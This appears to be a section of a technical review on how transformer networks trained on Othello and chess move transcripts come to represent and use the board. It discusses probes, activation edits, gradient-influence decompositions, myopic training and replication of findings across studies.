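1. **Legal play.** This is the probability on legal moves, along with Chawla and colleagues' score, for each move number and type of illegal move.
2. **The board.** New linear probes at every checkpoint and layer would show how much of the board is readable beyond what an untrained network and the transcript already provide. Occupied squares, colours and recent flips need separate scores. Running the final network's probes on earlier checkpoints as well would show whether the directions have moved.
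3. **Player-selective heads.** For each head, let $\bar m$ be the average attention weight on a move by the player about to move, and $\bar t$ the average weight on an opponent's move. The selectivity $S=(\bar m-\bar t)/(\bar m+\bar t)$ is then 1 for a pure mine-head, −1 for a pure theirs-head and 0 for a head that treats both players alike.
4. **Use of the board.** Researchers would flip a disc by editing the activations and record how the predictions change, with edits in random directions for comparison.

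Selectivity should exclude the first move, which Cao and colleagues describe as an attention sink. They found that the residual stream there has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at every other position. This fits the earlier guess that first-move heads put their unused attention weight there. If the first move were included, a head whose attention did not depend on the game could look like a mine-head at some positions and a theirs-head at others.

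The usual way of scoring edits also needs to change for early checkpoints, because they get many of their top predictions wrong even without an edit. It would be better to measure how much the edit changes the probability of the moves it makes legal or illegal. This works even when the network still gives much of its probability to illegal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity's results show why probes alone are not enough to establish that a network uses a board to choose its moves. One of their opponents steered the game towards positions where a board probe was most wrong. If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, this should have provoked many illegal moves. The network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 54% of these games, compared with 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random. They conclude that the probed board has no causal role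 in most of their networks. But their probe reads the last layer, where editing the board has no effect in OthelloGPT either, so the networks may use a board in earlier layers. A checkpoint study should therefore edit the middle layers.

Measuring the order would take a moderate amount of computation. Cao and colleagues report that fitting a probe takes minutes on one graphics processor. Five training runs with 100 checkpoints and eight layers each would require 4,000 probes, or about two weeks on one processor at five minutes per probe. Five runs are about the minimum for a claim about order, because if two features were equally likely to appear first, a particular one would do so in all five runs about 3% of the time.

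### What each order would mean

| Order of appearance | What it would suggest | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal play improves before colours are readable | The early improvement came from something else, such as which squares are occupied | Whether the finished network still uses this |
| Colours are readable before edits to them affect predictions | The network computes colours before it uses them in the form the probe reads | Whether it already uses them in some other form |
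| Player-selective heads form before colours are readable | The heads may be a precondition for the colours | Whether the colours would have formed without them |
| Colours are readable before player-selective heads form | The early colours came from another mechanism | Whether the heads took over later |
| Recent flips are readable before the colours of older discs | The network may look up flips to find colours | Whether it copies the flips or recomputes them |

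The board can count as "readable" only if the readout is more accurate than the board without flips. Heads that sort moves by player produce that board by themselves, so the third row would otherwise be almost trivial.

The approximate-board method predicts that accuracy spreads from early moves to late ones during training. Seeing this order would be weak evidence for the method, because early boards are simpler and most methods would get them right first. It would be stronger evidence if each layer became accurate for a given move only after the layer below had become accurate for the previous move.

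Two features that appear at the same checkpoint may have a common cause, such as the network having just learned which squares are neighbours. More frequent checkpoints may show which feature appeared first, but the earlier feature did not necessarily cause the later one. Rofin and colleagues address the cause more directly by tracing gradients to find which predictions lead the network to learn a feature.

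Researchers could also test whether readable colours depend on selective heads by forcing the heads to give equal weight to both players' moves for the first part of training. If colours still became readable at the usual time, they would not depend on selective heads. If colours became readable only after the restriction ended, that would be good evidence that selective heads are needed, at least for the method this network normally learns.

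Balogh and Jelasity trained some chess networks to make the board readable by a linear probe while also predicting moves. The extra training hardly changed how often games against a random opponent contained an illegal move for the network trained on 10 million random games (67% without it and 70% with it). Against an opponent that chose the moves the network considered least likely, the share fell from 52% to 39%. So a more readable board may help in unusual positions, but it doesn't generally produce legal play.

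Checkpoints could also help settle whether OthelloGPT's local rules are copies of a shared template. The starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, so most patterns have four versions that are equally common in random games. If the network learned the four versions at widely different times, and in a different order in each training run, it probably learned them separately. Learning them at the same time would be weaker evidence for a shared template, because four separate rules might also appear at about the same time if their examples are equally common.

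## Which training signals produce the board representation

Rofin and colleagues split every OthelloGPT training update according to the predictions that contributed to it, to find which predictions led the model to track discs. Checkpoints can show when the model learns to track a disc, but not which predictions caused this. The cause is hardest to explain for discs that have no effect on the next move, yet probes can read the colours of nearly all discs.

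### Discs that don't affect the next move

Suppose A3 and B3 are "mine", C3 is "theirs", and D3 and E3 are empty. D3 is a legal move because C3 lies between D3 and B3, and it would still be legal if A3 were "theirs". Unless A3 matters along its column or a diagonal, a network can predict the next move perfectly without knowing A3's colour.

Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an optimal predictor could do without it. They test a disc by changing its colour and working out the legal moves again. The disc is useful if the set of legal moves changes, and useless otherwise. Whether a disc is useful can change from one move to the next. After the opening D3, C3, all six discs on the board are useful.

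The test changes one disc at a time, so it misses discs that can substitute for each other. In the row above, changing only B3 also leaves D3 legal, because B3 and C3 would then both lie between D3 and A3. Based on this row alone, the test counts A3 and B3 as useless, although D3 would be illegal if both were "theirs". Some discs counted as useless therefore help with the next prediction. Misclassifying them should make the two groups look more alike, so it can't explain a difference between them.

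### Three routes from the loss to a disc

A3's colour can start to affect which moves are legal one turn later. If the player takes D3, C3 flips, so B3, C3 and D3 all belong to that player. The opponent can then play E3 if A3 is the opponent's disc. Otherwise, E3 is legal only if it captures along another line. An attention head at the next position could copy A3's colour from the current one, so computing it now could improve the next prediction.

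Training changes the weights using the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. To find out how much of the gradient passes through one vector, researchers can apply a stop-gradient. This leaves the vector's value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so no training signal flows back through it.

Let $L_j$ be the loss for the prediction made at position $j$. Let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with a stop-gradient on the residual stream at one chosen position $i$ and layer $k$. Rofin and colleagues define three parts of the gradient:

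$$
\begin{aligned}
G_{\text{direct}} &= \nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}\\
G_{\text{pre-cached}} &= \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)\\
G_{\text{shared}} &= \sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct part comes from the prediction at the chosen position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the chosen vector through attention. Earlier positions can't use it, so their terms are zero. The shared part contains every signal that doesn't pass through the vector. These signals still affect the vector because the network uses the same weights at every position.

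The three parts add up to the whole gradient, $\sum_j\nabla L_j$, because the stop-gradient terms cancel, so the split omits nothing and counts nothing twice.

In the example, the direct signal does not train the model to compute A3's colour. The pre-cached signal can come from predicting whether E3 is legal next turn. The shared signal comes from other positions where A3's colour matters, since weights trained to compute it there will also compute it here.

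Whether a gradient counts as direct or shared depends on the chosen position, so a gradient that is shared for move 30 may be direct for move 31. A large shared influence therefore indicates that the network learned to track a disc from its experience at other positions. It does not show whether the network needed the disc at those positions for the next prediction or for later ones.

### Measuring the influence of each route

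A large gradient need not have anything to do with the board, so the next step is to measure how far each part moves the network towards representing a given disc. Rofin and colleagues first train a network normally and fit linear probes to it. Each probe provides a direction $w$ for one square at one layer and position. They then compare the reading along this direction at an earlier stage of training, with weights $\theta$, to the reading in the finished network, with weights $\theta^*$:

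$$R=\tfrac12\big(\langle w,r_\theta\rangle-\langle w,r_{\theta^*}\rangle\big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream and $R$ is the mismatch between the two readings. The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the rate at which $R$ changes as the weights move along $G$:

$$I(G)=\langle\nabla_\theta R,\,G\rangle$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part of the update reduces the mismatch.

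As an invented example, suppose the reading for A3 is 1.0 in the finished network and 0.2 in the current one, so the mismatch is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. One training step raises the reading by 0.01 through the pre-cached part and by 0.03 through the shared part. To a first approximation, the mismatch falls by 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and three quarters of that fall comes from the shared part. The exact fall is 0.0312, because the mismatch shrinks slightly during the step.

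The influences over all steps add up to approximately the total fall in mismatch during training. Computing them requires a second training run, because the probe directions exist only after the first has finished. The second run starts from the same random weights and uses the same games in the same order, so it repeats the first exactly. Saving all the gradients from the first run would avoid the repetition but take too much disk space.

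The three gradients don't directly correspond to parts of the optimiser's step, because the optimiser, Adam, uses a running average of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Rofin and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each gradient and apply the same scaling to all three, so that the resulting parts add up exactly to Adam's step.

### What taught the network about useless discs

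They applied the method to a network with 6 layers, 4 heads per layer and a width of 256, trained on 5.12 million random games. It has less than a fifth of OthelloGPT's weights. To save computation, they measured influence only for the 16 central squares, at every fourth move from move 4 to move 56, and left out empty squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the accumulated influence:

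| Training signal | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal clearly helps the network represent useful discs, but its influence on useless discs is indistinguishable from zero. The other two signals do help it represent useless discs, which explains why it represents them, but less well than useful ones. In every layer, Rofin and colleagues' probes decode useful squares better than useless ones.

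The midpoints of the intervals give a rough idea of the proportions. For useless discs, the shared signal contributes 6.4 of a total of 7.2, and the pre-cached signal contributes 1.8. These add to more than the total because the direct midpoint is slightly negative. For useful discs, the total is 15.6, about half direct and half shared. So the network seems to represent a useless disc mainly because the same disc, or one in the same place, matters at other moves. Preparation for later positions seems to play a smaller part.

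The pre-cached signal has no clear influence on useful discs, which is odd because a disc that matters now will often matter next turn too. Perhaps the network already learns most of what it needs for later positions from the direct signal. The two groups' intervals for the pre-cached signal overlap slightly, though, so the real difference may be small.

All these figures come from a single training run, so the intervals can't reflect how much results vary between runs. The results for individual squares are noisy. The direct signal seems to become less important relative to the pre-cached one as the game goes on, but Rofin and colleagues say this needs more experiments. Edge and corner discs might also behave differently from central ones, since a disc in a corner can never flip.

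Using directions from the finished network can also misrepresent early learning. If the network first represents a disc along one direction and later along another, early learning may register as zero or even negative influence. Fitting new probes at each checkpoint, as in the study proposed earlier, would reveal such a shift. The first-order approximation is easier to check, by comparing the accumulated influence with the actual fall in mismatch.

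The results do not identify the circuit that computes the colours, because the previous colour circuit, a collection of local rules or a mixture of both could all produce the same totals. But the method could help to find it. The influence is a sum over individual weights, so it can be calculated separately for each head or neuron. If the pre-cached signal mainly changed the MLP weights that write recent flips, for example, that would suggest that the network learned to write flips for later positions to read.

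### Training without signals from later positions

A more direct way to test the pre-cached signal is to train a network without it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced this method, called myopic training. Attention heads still read earlier positions, but the gradient can't flow back through what they read. The loss on the prediction at move 31 can change how the network reads information from move 30, but it can't change the weights to make that information more useful.

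Wu and colleagues wanted to separate two explanations for why a network computes information that later positions use. The network might compute it specifically for later use, which they call pre-caching, or the information might be useful for the current prediction and also happen to help later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching, but the network still has an incentive to compute information that helps the current prediction.

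They first used a task that strongly favours pre-caching. The network receives a sequence of random numbers and at each position should usually output the current number, but sometimes the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten. The easiest solution is to compute the sine of each number when it arrives, although this never helps with the answer at that position. When 30% of answers required the sum, a normally trained two-layer network reached a scaled loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic one and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the normal network computed the sines in advance.

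With ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Breadcrumbs were therefore enough for most of what this model gained from context, although pre-caching became more important in larger models.

Othello seems to depend more on pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic training on Othello was much less stable and never reached the performance of normal training. Probes also recovered the board much less accurately from the myopic network. This experiment gives stronger evidence that later predictions help produce the board than the influence figures do, because it changes the training signal itself.

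However, myopic training might make an Othello network track all discs poorly, including those that matter for the next move. Many circuits need one layer to prepare information that a later layer collects from another position, and a myopic network may be unable to learn them. Rofin and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a simple task, finding the token that most often followed "A". A natural solution is for one layer to mark the tokens that come after an "A" and for the next layer to collect them. Normally trained networks answered correctly at least 99% of the time, but myopic ones only 76%. Measuring useful and useless discs separately in the myopic Othello network would show whether myopic training harms the useless ones more.

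The previous colour circuit could be one of the circuits that myopic training disrupts. It relies on a signal that a disc has just flipped, which heads at later positions copy. The legal moves depend on the disc's colour, not on how recently it flipped, so once the colour is correct, a separate flip signal adds little to the next prediction, but later positions could use it. If this is right, the pre-cached influence on the "flipped" direction should be large.

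The shared signal is harder to remove. Rofin and colleagues removed it in simple tasks by using one set of weights for the first half of the sequence and another for the second. In one task, the network read ten random tokens and then had to repeat the most common one. No prediction in the first half depended on which token was most common, so separate weights cut off the shared signal there. Networks trained with separate weights and without pre-caching had the most fragile representation of the feature.

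An Othello game has no such dividing line, because a disc can be useless at move 20, useful at move 21 and useless again at move 22. Two sets of weights would therefore still share most of what they learned within each half. The evidence that the shared signal contributes most to useless discs in Othello comes only from the influence measure, not from an experiment that removes the signal.

### Boards with the same legal moves

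If a network learns from the direct signal only the distinctions that affect the next move, it should be worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already found such a tendency in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by studying how trained networks generalise.

In one test, researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, shared by all transcripts leading to that board. They then trained the network further on 100 labelled examples and looked at its answers for other transcripts. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels to measure how often the network gave two transcripts the same answer. A network that generalised from the board should always give the same answer for transcripts that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should be unrelated.

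In random games, two transcripts that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order. A network that only compares lists of moves could therefore appear to recognise boards. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders, along with the partial games they contain.

The 12-layer transformer scored 0.625 for boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves, on a scale from 0 (it doesn't separate different boards at all) to 1 (it separates them perfectly). The other four types of network tested also separated boards better when the legal moves differed. Another type of network, called Mamba, was trained to output the whole board. The boards it got wrong often still had the right legal moves.

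The two scores may have a simpler explanation. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, and a network might confuse them for that reason alone. Comparing only pairs of boards that differ in the same number of discs would help to rule this out.

The networks represent more than the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained the same transformer to predict which colour has more discs on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict Othello moves. Counting discs requires the colour of every disc, including those that don't affect the legal moves, so learning to predict moves must have provided information well beyond the current legal moves.

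Rofin and colleagues' results could explain both findings. The direct signal gives the network extra training on the discs that determine the legal moves, while the pre-cached and shared signals train it on the rest. They also present the direct signal as the source of the tendency that Vafa and colleagues found. This is plausible, but Rofin and colleagues followed how single discs became readable during training, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a different, finished network generalises after further training. A closer test would repeat the random-label experiment on a myopic network, which lacks the pre-cached signal and so should confuse boards with the same legal moves more often than a normal network.

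### Why depth matters

Rofin and colleagues find that the difference between useful and useless squares in their probes grows with depth, and they suggest that the direct signal has more influence on deeper layers. The network's structure gives a reason to expect this, because later positions can use a layer's output only through the attention heads above it. In OthelloGPT, five layers of heads remain after layer 2, but only one remains after layer 6. None remain after layer 7, so the pre-cached signal there is exactly zero.

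This may also explain a result from the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained. They compared two gradients at the output of the last layer, one for predicting the next token and one for making the board readable by a linear probe. The gradients were almost perpendicular in all 24 networks, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.034, which suggests that learning to predict moves does little to make the board more readable there. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the representation.

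That conclusion holds for the last layer, but we would least expect the two tasks to help each other there, since the board is of little use to later positions or the final matrix at that point. The comparison would be more informative in a middle layer. Their attempt to improve the networks by adding a board-prediction loss has the same limitation, because they attached that loss to the last layer too.

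### Estimating pre-caching in a finished network

Retraining with the same seed is too expensive for large models, so Rofin and colleagues also derived an approximation that needs only the finished network. They change a feature at one position and measure how much each prediction shifts:

$$Q=\frac{\text{total shift in later predictions}}{\text{shift in the next prediction}}$$

The shift is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the change. Under some simplifying assumptions, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. In Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features related to code and text structure were especially common at both extremes. The approximation holds only near the end of training, so a feature with a high $Q$ could have started out as a direct feature.

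The same measurement would be easy to make on the original OthelloGPT. For A3 in the example, one would flip the disc's colour in the residual stream before the player takes D3, and leave all later positions unedited. The next prediction should hardly change. If later positions copy A3's colour from the edited residual stream, the probability of E3 should rise one move later, because the edited board would make E3 legal. If the probability didn't rise, the network would probably be recomputing A3's colour from other positions.

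## How the findings change with the training games

Most of the circuits researchers have traced in OthelloGPT come from networks trained on random games. Networks trained on other Othello games may track the board differently, or hardly track it at all. The easiest comparison is with Li and colleagues' other network, which has the same architecture but was trained on championship games.

### One board, two transcripts

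The transcripts D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 lead to the same board, so exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A network that chooses its moves from the board should treat the two alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built tests on this idea. (The random-label experiment on boards with the same legal moves comes from a later study, by Vafa, Chang and colleagues.)

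Checking only the next move can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players simply fill the board. A program picking columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. The tests therefore check longer continuations. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

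The compression test takes two transcripts that lead to the same board. The network generates 30 continuations from the first, and the pair passes only if the network also accepts all of them after the second.

The distinction test takes two different boards reached after the same number of moves. For example, F5 is legal both after D3, C3 and after D3, E3, but F3 is legal only after the second. Let $D$ contain all continuations that are legal from the first board but not from the second, and let $D_m$ contain those that the network accepts after the first transcript but not after the second. $B$ and $B_m$ are the parts of these sets in which the difference appears only at the last move. Then

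$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap D_m|}{|B|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

| Network | Same-board pairs passed | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
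| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network may be better than its score of zero suggests. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves contain about 1,500 moves, so a network that wrongly rejected just 0.2% of them would fail about 95% of pairs. The boards also came from random games, which are unlike the games this network was trained on. And the order of moves can reveal things about human players, such as how strong they are, so even an ideal predictor of human games might give different next-move probabilities for the same board when it was reached by different move orders.

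A second experiment avoids most of these objections because it counts only illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues had the networks play whole games, but occasionally replaced a network's move with another legal move chosen at random. Without these detours, both networks played only legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of a detour, the championship network completed 66% of its games legally, and when the chance was 10%, it completed only 5% legally. In a game of 60 moves, a 1% chance per move produces at least one detour in about 45% of games, so roughly three quarters of the games with a detour included an illegal move. The network trained on random games completed at least 97% of its games legally at every detour rate.

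### How many games, and what kind

The championship network also had far fewer training games, so the difference could come from the amount of data or from the kind of game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different amounts of both kinds of game. The table gives the percentage of top choices that were illegal for three of these models, in versions not pretrained on text. Each network was tested on the kind of game it was trained on.

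| Training games | GPT-2 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 49.2 | 65.8 | 48.2 |
| 20,000 random | 26.8 | 28.7 | 34.4 |
| 200,000 random | 13.6 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| 2 million random | 10.4 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| All random games (about 24 million) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| All championship games (about 130,000) | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

All seven models had error rates below 0.1% on the full set of random games, so near-perfect legal play does not depend on one architecture. It does seem to require many random games, since with 2 million about one choice in ten was still illegal. (Larger datasets may also have meant more training steps, which would have a similar effect.) Championship games are easier to predict legally because they resemble one another, and a network can do well on them while having learned much less about unusual boards. Earlier training on text did not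 generally help. GPT-2's error rate on championship games was 13.6% with that training and 5.6% without it.

When the networks had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates on the full set of random games were between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is puzzling because two moves with an error rate below 0.1% each should include an error less than 0.2% of the time, and Vafa and colleagues' network played entire games with very few errors. The two-move procedure may therefore measure something other than knowledge of the rules.

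Balogh and Jelasity separate the two factors better, because they trained chess networks on several quantities of both random and selected games. Against an opponent that moved at random, networks trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of their test games after 500,000 training games, 85% after 2 million and 67% after 10 million. For networks trained on human games, the rate was 82% after 500,000 training games and 11% after 16 million. The 11% makes that network look somewhat more reliable than it is, because its test games were about half as long as those of the network trained on 10 million random games, so it had fewer chances to make an illegal move.

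Balogh and Jelasity then started the games with 30 random legal moves by each player. From these positions, the network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 50% of games against the random opponent. Against the opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves, the rate rose from under 40% to 86%. So more data made the network more reliable, but mostly in positions like those in its training games.

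Training on random games does not always give better results than training on human games. Joshi and colleagues' checkers networks made legal moves far less often after training on 16 million random games than after training on a much smaller set of human games, perhaps because random games are especially hard to learn one character at a time.

Networks can also partly learn to handle situations that never occur in their training games. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess networks on games without any checks. They then tested the networks on pairs of positions with a king in check. Each pair used the same two moves, only one of which was legal in each position, and the legal move differed between the two positions. A network that ignored the board would favour the same move both times and never get a pair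 right. The smallest network, with 9.7 million parameters, got 65% of pairs right and the largest, with 163 million, got 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for networks trained on all games. Part of this ability may come from the rule that kings cannot move onto attacked squares, which still applies in games without checks. The experiment examined only outputs, so it does not establish how the networks represent the board.

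### What similar activations establish

Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different architectures learn the same representation. They took two networks' final-layer activations for the same games and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. In one version they fitted the map to matching positions, and in the other they used a method that found the matches automatically. The average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%.

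They regard this as stronger evidence for a board representation than probes provide, which is hard to accept because two networks that represented only the latest move and the move number would also have similar activations. The comparison includes no untrained networks to show how much similarity to expect without learning. The aligned networks had seen only 20,000 games each, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. In OthelloGPT, editing the board representation at the final layer has no effect. The result shows that the networks' activations have much in common, but testing whether what they share is the board would require probes or edits that carry over from one network to another.

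### One network for two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues ran such a test within a single network. They trained networks of OthelloGPT's size on standard Othello mixed with one of three variants:

- **NoMidFlip** flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line. If Black holds B3 and plays F3 with white discs on C3, D3 and E3 between them, D3 stays white.
- **DelFlank** starts from a different position, allows any move next to one's own disc, and removes outflanked discs instead of flipping them.
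- **Iago** is standard Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

They fitted separate probes for the two games in each mixed network. For standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers, as expected, since the two boards nearly always agree. The similarity was about 0.67 for DelFlank. For Iago it was 0.03, no better than chance, but a single rotation of the space raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. The same kind of rotation, applied to the residual stream after any of layers 0 to 6, let the network continue a standard game with the right moves in Iago's scrambled vocabulary, so the network had learned one representation of the board for both sets of names.

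Edits gave the strongest evidence that the two games share a board representation. Chawla and colleagues used the probe for standard Othello to change discs in the model's representation of a DelFlank game, and the predicted moves changed almost as they did with DelFlank's own probe. The edits covered all eight layers at once, so they can't show which layers share the representation.

Many transcripts are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip, so the network sometimes has to account for two possible boards. In layers 0 to 3, a probe for which game is being played does no better than one given only the list of moves. From layer 4 onwards, it is about 90% accurate. The two games' directions for a square also diverge in later layers, most of all for squares where the two boards often differ. How often they differ explains 35% of the variation in this divergence after layer 4, 73% after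 layer 5 and 95% after layer 7.

Chawla and colleagues traced the split to a short path. The MLP in layer 3 marks the squares on which the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 4 passes on which game fits better. By pushing this path in one direction or the other, they could shift the model toward either game's rules. Moves legal only in standard Othello normally received 48% of the probability on moves legal in exactly one of the games. This share rose to 68% with a push in one direction and fell to 1% with a push in the other. Pushing the next most important head in layer 4 in the same way changed nothing. This is one of the few cases in which an intervention has confirmed what a particular head in an Othello network does.

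With DelFlank, the network selected standard Othello in its early layers, whereas with NoMidFlip it kept both boards until the middle layers. Random DelFlank games soon break the rules of standard Othello, and only about 19 in 20 million would still be legal in both games at move 10. On longer transcripts that fit both games, a probe after layer 4 read the standard board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Edits in layers 1 and 2 could shift the network towards DelFlank, but edits in layer 4 could not. The layer in which a step happens can therefore depend on the mix of training games, even when the architecture stays the same.

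### Chess networks trained on human games

The championship Othello network seemed to show that only random games lead to a usable board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had too few games. He trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as the Othello network had. He fitted the same linear probes to these networks and to untrained copies. To test whether the trained networks use the board, he erased a piece from a network's internal board when the network was about to move that piece.

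| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Squares read correctly, trained | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Squares read correctly, untrained | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Moves legal without the piece, before the edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Moves legal without the piece, after the edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Moves legal on the true board, after the edit | 81.8% | 85.4% |

Training closed 96% to 98% of the gap between the untrained networks and a perfect score. The untrained networks are a weak baseline, because a list of which piece last arrived on each square would probably score much higher than their 75%.

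The last two rows show that at least 6.6% of the larger network's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only with the erased piece gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. The network must have treated the square as empty in those cases. If the edit had only stopped the network from moving the erased piece, its remaining moves would also have been legal on the true board.

In both networks, the board was most accurate about three quarters of the way through the layers, so the larger network needed twice as many layers to reach that point. OthelloGPT's accuracy also levels off about three quarters of the way through. That seemed to fit the idea that the network combines blocks of moves in six rounds, but Karvonen's result suggests that networks may spread the work over however many layers they have.

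A network can also learn about players' skill from human games, but not from random ones. Probes classified players as weak or strong with 90.5% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 69.3% in an untrained copy. Adding the direction for skill raised the network's win rate against a chess program from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. An account of how such a network chooses moves would therefore have to include its representation of skill as well as the board.

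### Which findings have been repeated

| Finding | Networks that support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the board | Original OthelloGPT, new copies by Hazineh and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues, smaller Othello networks, chess and checkers networks | Few repeats with different seeds |
| Editing the board changes the predicted moves | Original OthelloGPT, the same two sets of copies, several chess networks | Not found in one-layer networks, not tested in checkers |
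| Some heads sort moves by player | Original OthelloGPT, new networks with one and eight layers, the 6-layer network of He and colleagues, fewer heads in chess | Othello networks trained on human games |
| Attention patterns hardly change between games | One OthelloGPT | Any second network |
| Heads copy an average of previous colours | One OthelloGPT, with a partly similar example in He and colleagues' network | A second network, and a test of the effect on moves |
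| Neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal | OthelloGPT in two studies, similar sparse features in a 6×6 network | Whether each training run learns the same patterns |
| A neuron flips one line of discs by a rough rule | One OthelloGPT | Any second network |
| Later predictions help produce the board | The 6-layer network of Rofin and colleagues | Other seeds and the full-sized network |

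The finding that these networks represent the board and use it is thus well supported across network sizes and games, but most explanations of how a network computes the board come from one or two networks. Repeated training runs with different random starting weights are especially rare. Chawla and colleagues, for example, trained each of their networks only once, and other runs might have learned different algorithms, as with permutations.

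Researchers could close some of these gaps without training new networks. Chawla and colleagues have published their trained networks, including one trained only on standard Othello. Researchers could measure how much that network's attention patterns vary and look in it for a counterpart of the A4 neuron, L1N421.
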